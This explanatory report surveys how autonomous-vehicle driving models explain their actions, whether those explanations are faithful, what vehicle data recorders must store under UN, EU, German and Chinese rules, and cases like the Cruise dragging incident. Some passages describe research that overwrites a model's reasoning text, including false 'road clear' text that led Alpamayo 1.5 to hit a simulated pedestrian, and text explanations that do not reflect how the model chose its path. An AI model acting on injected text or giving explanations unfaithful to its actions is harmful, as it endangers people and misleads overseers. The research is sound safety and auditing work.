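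In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) labelled 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Lane-keeping explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases and lane-change explanations in 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the planned path, so about half of the outputs (74 of 150) had a reliable reason that matched the path. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving would probably give better figures. One person labelled most of the outputs.

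Agreement between the text and the car's path is hard to measure. Manalu and colleagues checked whether paths ended up on the side that the text named. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. But a car that moves left within a lane that bends right can still end up to the right of its original heading. Yu and colleagues therefore built their monitor to measure paths relative to the lane, and it improved all four of the language models they used as judges. Curved lanes may explain some of the apparent contradictions in the other 84 cases.

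### Replacing the text

An explanation can agree with the car's action without having influenced it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a stricter standard than agreement. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, and no other route from the images to the planner may restore the original plan. They prove that agreement at each step is necessary to meet this standard but not sufficient. They also distinguish useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 samples from Alpamayo models, further training often improved the path while the text stayed the same or got worse.

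Researchers at Uber AV Labs used a simulator to test whether replacing a driving model's text changes its planned path (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). They first measured how often each model's driving matched its text. ORION, which was trained in that simulator, matched in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation, and did better overall than the Alpamayo models. Replacing ORION's text changed its plan, but the effect did not depend on what the text meant. A passage that ORION had written while braking shortened the planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order did so in 81.4 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres, and a string consisting only of the word "depicts" did so in 90.4 per cent, by 0.85 metres.

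The meaning of the text affected the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned path by 0.35 to 0.39 metres at two seconds, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting text about a car, the vehicle had covered 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo 1.5's text was therefore more faithful than the other model's, even though it agreed less with the vehicle's motion. Timing explains part of the poor agreement, because the vehicle slowed early and the text still called for braking when it was already crawling.

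*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model. When reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration were inserted into the same scene, the model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had images or its recent motion. Manalu and colleagues found a result in between. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they compared each edit with a rewording that kept the meaning. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path 0.64 metres more than rewording it did, a difference equal to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

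The effect is called "strong" in one study and "weak" in the other partly because Nguyen and colleagues compare the shift with the normal variation between steps, while Manalu and colleagues compare it with the effect of blinding the car. Nguyen and colleagues also used simulated images unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably reduced the influence of vision relative to the text, and they call their figures upper bounds. Neither point explains why *CausalDriveBench* found no effect, and that conflict remains unresolved. Results for the other models are more consistent. Deleted or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION about five times as much as a change of meaning did, yet on one set of scenes AutoVLA's path went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 cases. An operator watching AutoVLA would see the text and driving agree nearly every time and could not tell that the driving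 hardly depended on the text.

When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had cited, the model's new explanation never described it as still present. The stated reasons therefore reflect the scene, even where the path does not follow them.

### Faithful text can cause a crash

A model that bases its plan on its stated reasons will sometimes act on false ones. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5, which always stopped without the false text, hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It also did so in three of four trials with the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, but the text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. This evidence comes from only a few trials in an unfamiliar simulator. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, found that even a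 reason that reads correctly can make the plan worse if the model follows it at full strength. Their system adjusts the text's influence at each step of planning and can reduce it to zero. A reviewer would need those settings in the log to know how much the text influenced the plan.

The text can help designers detect unsafe paths even if it does not determine the path. In Yu and colleagues' reliable cases, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), disturbing the sensors moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 21.8 metres on average when the text changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. The disturbance may well have changed both, so this does not show that the text steers the car, but a change in the text can still serve as a warning.

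All these experiments concern the driving policy, whose text explains the nominal action. If the policy writes "keep speed, lane clear" and a safety filter then brakes, the operator has a reason for a command that the car never executed. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits on such models still come mainly from rule-based software and shields outside the models. An explanation of the control adjustment would have to use the filter's own data, such as the original and adjusted commands and the binding constraint. A reviewer could then check the explanation against the log.

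### The value of a reason that may be false

There is a good practical case for these methods. Many learned controllers will never have a readable formula, and an operator cannot use a list of network values. Explanations in words can also be adapted to the listener, unlike a table of multipliers. Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that explanations should depend on what the person has already seen, since a driver who is watching a pedestrian gains nothing from a message about them. They are studying how 37 experienced drivers explain their driving aloud, in order to build templates from what people say rather than from what developers assume.

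Critics reply that a plausible but false reason is worse than none, because a reviewer who reads "braked for the cyclist" may stop looking for the real one.

Whether the critics are right depends on whether reviewers check the explanations. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer takes 60 minutes to find a cause from scratch and 10 minutes to test a suggested cause in a replay, and that 80 per cent of suggestions are right. Testing the suggestion first and searching only if it fails takes 22 minutes on average, and would still save time if only one suggestion in five were right. At 80 per cent accuracy, a reviewer who skips the test saves more time but gets one case in five wrong, without knowing which. Safety drivers and remote assistants have no replay to run, so how far they can rely on an explanation depends on tests that someone else carried out beforehand.

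## What vehicles record and who can read it

Engineers can use a replay to test the stated reason for a vehicle's action only if the vehicle recorded enough data to reproduce the event. Governments have begun to specify what automated vehicles must store, mainly to help investigators explain crashes. These rules are less useful to a reviewer who wants to know why a car braked hard without need in an incident that injured nobody. The manufacturer usually holds the record, so anyone else needs its cooperation, a regulator's powers or a court order to read it.

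### What an auditor needs from the log

To reconstruct a control adjustment, an auditor needs the sensor data about the road, the nominal action, the executed command, the condition that triggered the change, the parameters in force, and the software version, all timestamped by the same clock.

Differences between a vehicle's clocks are easy to overlook, but they can make a log show events in the wrong order. Suppose the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds behind the brake controller's. In the log, a van comes into view at 11.9 seconds and the brakes come on at 12.0, so the car seems to have braked for the van. But by the controller's clock, the van came into view at 12.2, after the car had braked, so something else must have caused the braking.

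Most items on this list take up little space. To use invented figures, fifty numbers of four bytes each, stored ten times a second, come to about 7 megabytes an hour, while eight cameras recording at 5 megabits per second each produce 18 gigabytes, or about 2,500 times as much. This suggests that limited storage is a reason to save video only around important events, but not a reason to discard a filter's scores.

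### Two UN instruments that do not bind anyone yet

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). There are two because countries cooperate under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should start to incorporate some or all of the text into its national rules, or state in writing why it cannot.

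UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected date of about a month after the vote for the rules to enter into force. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for Regulation No. 185. Members have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027.

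Both texts require vehicles to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes two kinds of record. The first is a list of time-stamped events, such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state. The second is continuous data from around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. The drafters later moved this guidance into an annex of each text.

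The version that went to the World Forum in March left blank the field for whether images are compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for recorders agreed in April to enter "Mandatory", with images covering the 7 seconds before and the 7 seconds after the triggering event. The Forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted the matching amendments in May, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists data recording among the points that changed in the final June version. A vehicle that executes ten commands a second would execute 140 in those 14 seconds.

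### Where a filter's decision goes missing

The summaries of the UN provisions name only some of what an auditor needs:

| What an auditor needs | What the summaries name |
|---|---|
| Sensed state of the road | Images and sensor information around a triggering event |
| Nominal action | Nothing |
| Executed command | The vehicle's motion, from which a reviewer can estimate the command |
| Trigger | Flags for a fallback or for leaving the permitted conditions |
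| Parameters | Nothing |
| Software version | Nothing, although an earlier UN rule requires it |
| Shared clock | Time stamps on events |

Nothing in them obliges a manufacturer to store a filter's risk score, its blending weight or the command it overruled.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, lists braking initiated by the driving system among the events a DSSAD logs. This helps an investigator establish whether a human or the software braked. But the rules treat the policy and the filter as parts of one automated driving system. If the car in the van example brakes at −2, a flag for software braking is the same whether the policy proposed −2 or the filter changed a proposal of +1 to −2, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which component to retrain.

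UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier rule, has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It requires a recorder to log the start of an emergency manoeuvre and any reduction or suppression of the driver's input. Reducing or suppressing that input is close to a control adjustment, except that the overruled command comes from a human. Investigators must also be able to identify the software present at the time of each event. So regulators have already asked for this kind of information, at least where the overruled command was a human's.

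Recording only when a triggering event occurs leaves a further gap. When a filter works, there is no collision, and when it brakes for a shadow on an empty road, there is usually none either. Suppose a fleet's filters brake hard 1,000 times and two of those cases end in collisions. A recorder that saves the detailed series only for collisions keeps those two cases, and a reviewer who wants to know how often the filters brake needlessly has no detail on the other 998. The recorder group discussed near misses as a possible trigger in March 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it still had to clarify what a near miss is and what recording one would contribute to safety.

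In the same March session, the group also chose a recording rate of ten samples a second over two for future versions of the ordinary crash recorder. Regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents, though industry objected to the burden. Uber's software in Tempe stopped suppressing its brakes 0.2 seconds before impact, and at two samples a second, that whole interval could have fallen between two entries.

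Ordinary crash recorders are not enough for an audit. The EU rule for cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, and the date and time of the event from the recorded data, partly because the data is kept impersonal. Without the date, a reviewer cannot match a crash to the software release the car was running. The rule also does not require a manufacturer to record an item if the vehicle lacks a system designed to provide it. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard, sets a minimum list of data and a common format, on the grounds that the driving system may be the only source of evidence about a collision.

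### Reading and protecting the data

Regulation No. 157 requires protection against manipulation of the stored data, such as deletion, and the DSSAD guidance also includes security requirements. Such protection stops someone from editing the record afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the software from recording the wrong data. In the simulated attack on RAIL's commands, a tamper-proof recorder would still store the attacker's steering as the nominal action.

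GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which DSSAD data must be easy to retrieve through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. A vehicle with manual controls would also have to show on its own display when someone switched automated driving on or off, with restrictions on the time stamps to protect personal data. A safety driver could therefore use the display to check whether a person or the system was driving, but not to find out why the car braked. The guidance is unfinished, and the working party hopes that the World Forum will adopt it in March 2027.

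### What the manufacturer has to show the authorities

The UN texts rely less on the recorder than on what manufacturers do before and after a vehicle goes on sale. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk over the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must then monitor its vehicles in service and report on them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks.

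The authority's review of the safety case could make up for some of what the recorder omits. A manufacturer that relies on a filter in its safety case will need evidence that the filter intervenes when it should. The authority can ask how the company obtained that evidence, and may learn a good deal about the filter as a result. This process does not give a remote assistant or safety driver access to that information.

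The drafters have also left several relevant subjects for a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029. Their list, on GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance, the DSSAD itself, changes to software parameters, and driving systems built as a single neural network. A Japanese paper from October 2026 warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce the behaviour of a single-network system or find the root cause of an accident. A British paper from the same month separates remote assistance from remote driving, fleet management and remote shutdown. It proposes agreeing on definitions before considering new requirements, such as how a vehicle must behave when expected help does not arrive. American rules are no further along, with NHTSA collecting comments until July 2027 on possible chapters of voluntary guidance, two of which would cover remote assistance and data recording.

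### European, German and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act largely exempts vehicles that fall under EU type-approval law, under which authorities approve a model before it goes on sale. For these vehicles, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI that serves as a safety component. The logging duty therefore reaches a car's filter only if the Commission includes it in those rules. The place to add it would be *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles and was last amended in March 2026.

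German law comes closer to what an auditor needs. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021 for vehicles that drive without a human on board, requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 types of data. These include the software state, commands sent to the vehicle from outside, network delay, and which safety systems were switched on or off. The keeper must also store what triggered a safety system. Depending on how authorities interpret that phrase, it could cover the condition that made a filter intervene. The keeper must store the data after crashes, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and whenever the technical supervisor (a human who oversees the vehicle remotely) intervenes.

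The German law also partly settles who can access the data. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand them from the keeper, and so can people who need them to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. But none of the 13 data types corresponds to a nominal action or a blending weight, so even a well-informed claimant might learn that a safety system intervened without learning how much it changed the command.

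China has a mandatory national standard for the recorder, GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It specifies what the recorder must store and how the data must survive a crash. China is also preparing a broader rule on automated driving. Its representative told the UN working party in January that this rule follows the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

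### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's behaviour, and published both reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misjudged the woman's position at the moment of impact and therefore classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, but would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision of this kind. One of its side cameras had the woman's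 lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not classify or track them as a person.

An auditor would ask the same questions about the pull-over, which was a fallback manoeuvre, as about a filter's change to a single command. Video shows that the car dragged the woman but not why, and a viewer might reasonably assume that the software had failed to notice the collision. Exponent could rule this out because Cruise's logs recorded how the software had classified the impact. The summaries of the UN provisions do not mention this type of internal decision.

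The record existed within hours. The people who needed it received it at very different times:

| When | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, minutes after the crash | Cruise's remote assistance centre | A 14-second clip that ended before the dragging |
| 3 October, early morning | Cruise staff | A 45-second video that included the dragging |
| 3 October, later that day | NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office | A showing of the longer video, with connection problems and no spoken mention of the dragging |
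| 13 October | The DMV | Its own copy of the longer video |

By the time of the meetings on 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's representatives meant to show officials the video without explaining it, but the poor connection probably prevented the officials from seeing all of it clearly. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

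Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive the officials at those meetings. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that conclusion deserves some caution. In November 2024 the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

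The UN recording rules would have helped with part of this, because an authority that can read a recorder through a standard interface doesn't have to depend on a company's video call. But Cruise's first clip missed the dragging even though it was 14 seconds long, the same length as the UN window for images. A window that ends 7 seconds after impact may capture a second movement that starts immediately, but it will miss one that starts after 8 seconds unless that movement triggers its own recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have since asked the UN group to consider what vehicles should record after stopping in a fallback.

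### Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise knew that it had the data, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed for years whether the decisive record still existed. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had his foot on the accelerator while he looked for his dropped phone.

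Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and other data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find any. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with signs that Tesla had received it, and Tesla eventually located its copy. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence, while the company attributed its earlier answers to error. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected the obstacles ahead and had not warned the driver.

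In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal. The verdict concerned Tesla's liability and set no general rule on who owns a vehicle's data.

Autopilot requires a driver who supervises at all times, so a DSSAD would not have been compulsory in this car even under the new UN rules. The case still shows how much access to data depends on where they are stored. The owner had the car but needed a specialist to read its chips, and only Tesla could search the server that held the more convenient copy. An incident reviewer at Tesla would have faced far fewer obstacles than the injured man did, provided the company could locate the files.

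### Which version braked?

A complete recording of the road is of limited use without a record of which software was driving. Companies can label and store each release, but this is harder when the software keeps learning during a drive, as RAIL's shield selector does, because its parameters can change between two adjustments on the same trip.

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary labels fail for robots that learn in the field. A version number refers to fixed software, which no longer exists after a month of learning. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, changes completely when a single parameter changes, so the hash taken at approval stops matching after the first update. A supplier can also replace a model without changing its name, for example when the robot uses the model over a network, although Qin and colleagues know of no robotics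 incident caused by this.

A reviewer can't reliably work out the version from behaviour either. In tests that Qin and colleagues summarise, a set of questions about governance did not distinguish two leading AI models. Testing can reveal a changed model only if the change affects the answers, and two filters might respond identically in 1,000 test scenes but differently to the van.

One proposal bases a robot's identity on what it may do rather than on its parameters. A "boundary contract" lists the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority, permitted capabilities and the keys of those who may update the contract. The robot's public identity is a hash of this contract. A monitor outside the learned software checks the effect of every proposed action against the contract. The system allows learning that stays within the contract and records it in a signed history. Any change that would widen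 the contract, such as a new type of action or a different model supplier, requires the operator's signature and changes the hash.

For a car, the contract might allow the filter to brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and to adjust its braking threshold between 4 and 6 metres. The identity would stay the same if the filter learned to move its threshold from 5 to 5.5 metres, but it would change if someone raised the upper limit of that range to 7 metres, and the record would show who signed.

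This shows who authorised the filter to behave as it did, but does not by itself show which parameters produced a particular adjustment. If the contract allowed both weights in the earlier example of overnight retraining, Monday's car and Tuesday's car would have the same identity. The reviewer would still need a record of the weight used, either in the signed history or in the vehicle's log. Qin and colleagues promise that every past action can be reconstructed against the contract in force at the time, which is weaker than promising that the calculation can be reconstructed.

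A hash can still help with that if the vehicle records a new one with every adjustment, since each hash identifies the parameters at the moment it was recorded. The company must also keep the parameters, because nobody can recover them from the hash. This takes little storage for a small component. The selector for RAIL's three example shields has nine coefficients, and storing all of them ten times a second takes 360 bytes per second. A network with half a billion parameters of two bytes each fills a gigabyte, so storing it at the same rate would take 10 gigabytes per second. A company could instead store the network once and then log every update in order. A reviewer could then rebuild any later state, as long as the updates give exactly the same result when repeated.

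The proposal's guarantee holds only if the monitor judges the effects of actions correctly, which Qin and colleagues describe as an open problem. Their main example is a system they built, as they disclose, and they tested effect tracing only in software. On a road, the effect of braking depends on the traffic behind, so a monitor would have to solve much the same problem as the safety filter it supervises.

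Regulators have not settled how closely to monitor changes to a vehicle's AI models. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a plan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, under which manufacturers would control data, testing and model changes through an audited management system, without a new approval for each model update. This would save companies a lot of paperwork, but outside reviewers would depend on the manufacturer's account of which version was running. The simplest safeguard is to let the vehicle learn only between trips. The same version then issues every command during a trip, and the company has to keep each version in a form it can still run if a court or an investigator asks for it years later.

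## Whether operators can use explanations while the vehicle is moving

An engineer can replay a recorded adjustment as often as they like, but a safety driver or remote operator has to react while the vehicle is moving or holding up traffic. Researchers have only partly tested whether explanations help these drivers and operators. Most experiments compared displays, alerts or ways of giving commands, and most participants were not trained operators.

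The results are easy to overstate because "the explanation helped" can refer to four different outcomes. If a car brakes for a van and displays "braking for van", the driver may like the message, trust the car more, understand the car well enough to predict whether it will brake for the next van, or make better or faster decisions about whether to override an adjustment. Questionnaires can measure liking and trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Measuring understanding requires a prediction test, and judging decisions requires cases where the right decision is known.

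### An alert that discouraged intervention

A remote monitor watches several vehicles and decides which need help, without driving or advising any of them. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people played this role in four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles on one large screen. The vehicles stopped now and then, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to identify any vehicle that was stuck and assign it to an imaginary colleague. The paper mentions no operator training.

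Each vehicle's video had a timer showing how long it had been stationary, a short text such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border that turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill. Bogg and Birrell expected the amber alert to help people notice stuck vehicles. To test this, they removed it from one vehicle's last stop in each trial. The vehicle needed help in half of these cases and only needed time in the rest.

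Without the alert, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Converting the published test statistics gives effect sizes of about 0.58 for vehicles that needed help and 0.65 for those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. So the alert prevented some unnecessary interventions but also some necessary ones. It made people more reluctant to act, but this does not mean it helped them identify the vehicles that were stuck.

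Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to an urge to do something about a stopped vehicle, which the alert relieved by suggesting that the vehicle was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation lies in the instructions, which defined amber as a stop that was probably temporary and green as a vehicle that was not stationary. When the alert was missing, the border presumably stayed green while the timer kept counting, so a monitor who noticed both had good reason to suspect a fault. The comparison also rests on only two events of each kind per person, always at the end of a trial, when people may have behaved differently anyway.

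The text messages had a stronger effect than the colours. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a message requested help, and left the vehicle alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. This shows that people read the messages and acted on them, but not that they checked whether they were correct. The 94 per cent figure also does not measure how often participants caught a stuck vehicle that had not requested help, because most vehicles without a request were probably fine.

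The study also found that participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. One participant said that as time passed without new information, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate and to suspect a malfunction. Several wanted to know what the passengers were doing, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle, a view that Motional's remote agents do not have.

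From these results, Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. This relies on the vehicle detecting when it is unsure. The Cruise car in San Francisco misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and began the manoeuvre designed for side impacts. A monitor would have received confirmation that the car was performing as expected, even though someone needed to step in.

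### What experts want on the screen

Remote operators have limited room on their screens, so an explanation has to compete with other information. Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts, each with at least a year of experience in teleoperation, to rate 57 items that a screen could show permanently. A rating of 0 meant irrelevant, 1 meant nice to have and 2 meant necessary. Four experts rated the items for remote assistance and five for remote driving. Some of the averages were:

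| Item | Assistant, while helping | Remote driver, while taking over | Remote driver, while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| The vehicle's predicted path | 1.75 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Explanation | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The experts rated explanations highest for the moment when a remote driver takes over. This makes sense because a person about to drive needs to know why the software could not continue, but has less use for explanations once they are steering. For most of the process, the experts cared more about what the vehicle could detect and where it was going than about the reasons for its actions.

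These opinions come from very small groups. An average of 0.50 among four people could mean that one considered explanations necessary and three thought them irrelevant. The experts also rated only permanent displays, so the low score is not evidence against a message that appears briefly when the vehicle brakes hard.

Wolf and colleagues then built a mock-up for remote assistance that included only items averaging at least 1, a cutoff that excluded explanations. In an online test, 36 people with an average age of 26 guided a vehicle through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. The full version showed the same items throughout, while the reduced version hid some of them when the vehicle was driving itself. Average completion time fell from 76.7 seconds with the full version to 64.8 with the reduced one, a large effect (0.66), and the usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out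 of 100.

Operators were faster with less information, but practice could account for the whole improvement. Everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, a problem that Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the two versions.

People's ratings of information also depend on what can go wrong in the test. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml asked 18 participants in Karlsruhe to rate, from 1 to 7, how relevant various items had been for helping a stopped vehicle. All of them gave the front camera view a 7. Sensor information averaged 2.4 and passenger information 1.2, but in this experiment no sensor failed and no passenger mattered to the solution. Operators have little use for a display of sensor faults until a fault occurs, and such faults often cause wrong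 adjustments.

### Half a minute per request

The Karlsruhe experiment gives a rough idea of how long a remote assistant needs for a single request. The participants were "potential" remote operators aged 19 to 35, prepared only by an explanation and three practice runs. They watched recordings of six real traffic situations, such as roadworks and narrow streets, and solved each one in three ways: drawing a path for the vehicle, setting waypoints, and telling the software what kind of obstacle it was facing.

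| Method | Average time | Workload, from 1 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the obstacle | 28.1 s | 5.0 |
| Drawing a path | 33.6 s | 6.9 |
| Setting waypoints | 36.3 s | 6.2 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but classifying the obstacle caused significantly less workload than the other two methods. Participants liked waypoints least. They got faster over the 18 runs, partly because they saw each of the six situations three times, so an experienced operator would probably need less time than these averages.

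Classifying the obstacle is the closest of the three methods to an audit. The screen marks the object blocking the vehicle, and the operator decides whether it is static, dynamic or not an obstacle. If the software has stopped for a plastic bag, the operator corrects the classification and the vehicle plans its own path. The results suggest that people can correct one clearly displayed classification in about half a minute. But Nick and colleagues measured time, workload and opinions, and did not report how often the answers were right. The vehicle had also already stopped and requested help, whereas a safety filter usually acts without operator input.

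Operators have less time for each vehicle when several need help at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people aged 18 to 28, with no experience of remote control, guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. Participants had 120 seconds in total to handle between one and four simultaneous requests by drawing a path, setting waypoints, or choosing from paths that the software suggested.

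People missed more requests as the number rose, especially when they had to draw the paths. The method had a very large effect on missed requests, with a partial eta squared of about 0.71, calculated from the published test values. This statistic measures how much of the otherwise unexplained variation a factor accounts for. Participants preferred choosing from suggested paths and rated that method highest for usability, although they found it less satisfying. This method also kept the vehicles closest to the middle of their lanes, with a summed deviation of 96 metres, compared with 130 for drawn paths and 132 for waypoints.

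Some of this advantage was built in. At the initial zoom level, getting through the roadworks took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn paths. Suggested paths also followed the lanes automatically, so they were bound to score well on lane position. Colley and colleagues did not test whether people would notice and reject a bad suggestion, as an operator who approves a vehicle's plan must be able to do.

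With four requests in 120 seconds, an operator has 30 seconds for each, about as long as people in Karlsruhe needed just to enter a solution. If each request came with a 25-word explanation that took six seconds to read, reading all four would use a fifth of the available time. The interface in this experiment displayed the reason for each request, but the reason was always roadworks, and participants spent most of their time looking at the main view of the road. To be worth reading, an explanation would have to save at least as much time as it took to read, or prevent mistakes serious enough to justify the delay.

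### A filter that corrects racing drivers

*Safety with Agency*, by researchers at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, is the only one of these studies to include a learned safety filter. Its 83 participants were university staff and students, most of whom had driven a car but never raced. They drove in a realistic racing simulator while the filter adjusted their steering, throttle and braking, rather than the output of a driving policy.

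The filter relies on a neural network trained over 12.8 million simulated steps. For a situation *s* and a command *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the smallest distance that the car would keep from the edge of the track and the nearest rival if it executed *a* now and then drove as safely as possible. *V*(*s*) is the best value that any command can achieve. The filter accepts the driver's command if

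*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.7 × *V*(*s*)

For example, if the safest possible driving would keep the car at least 2 metres clear, the filter accepts any command that still lets the car stay 1.4 metres clear. If the driver's command fails this test, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of it and a learned fallback command. It uses the passing mixture closest to the driver's command, so the fallback gets only as much weight as needed.

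The researchers compared this filter with one that used the same network but switched entirely to the fallback command at the last moment. Twenty-nine people drove with each filter, and 25 drove with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five without help. They knew they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, but not what kind.

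The blending filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the switching filter, but its average change was about 40 per cent smaller. Drivers who used it felt significantly more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. They also had far fewer accidents than drivers without a filter. Accidents did not differ significantly between the two filters.

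This is good evidence that people prefer small, early corrections to large, late ones, but it is not evidence about explanations. Both groups saw arrows on the screen showing how far each filter had changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs, so the arrows cannot account for the difference between the groups. The arrows also showed only what the filter did, not why it did it.

The study also measured trust and understanding, but these results are weaker. Drivers with the blending filter rated the assistant as more trustworthy and competent than drivers without a filter did, but the drivers without a filter had no assistant to rate. To measure understanding, the researchers used two opposite statements about whether the assistant's actions made sense and two about whether they were predictable. Answers to the two statements about predictability hardly agreed with each other, with a consistency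 score of 0.18. The score for making sense was 0.56, and the usual minimum is 0.7. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups in whether the actions made sense, and no driver had to predict what the filter would do next.

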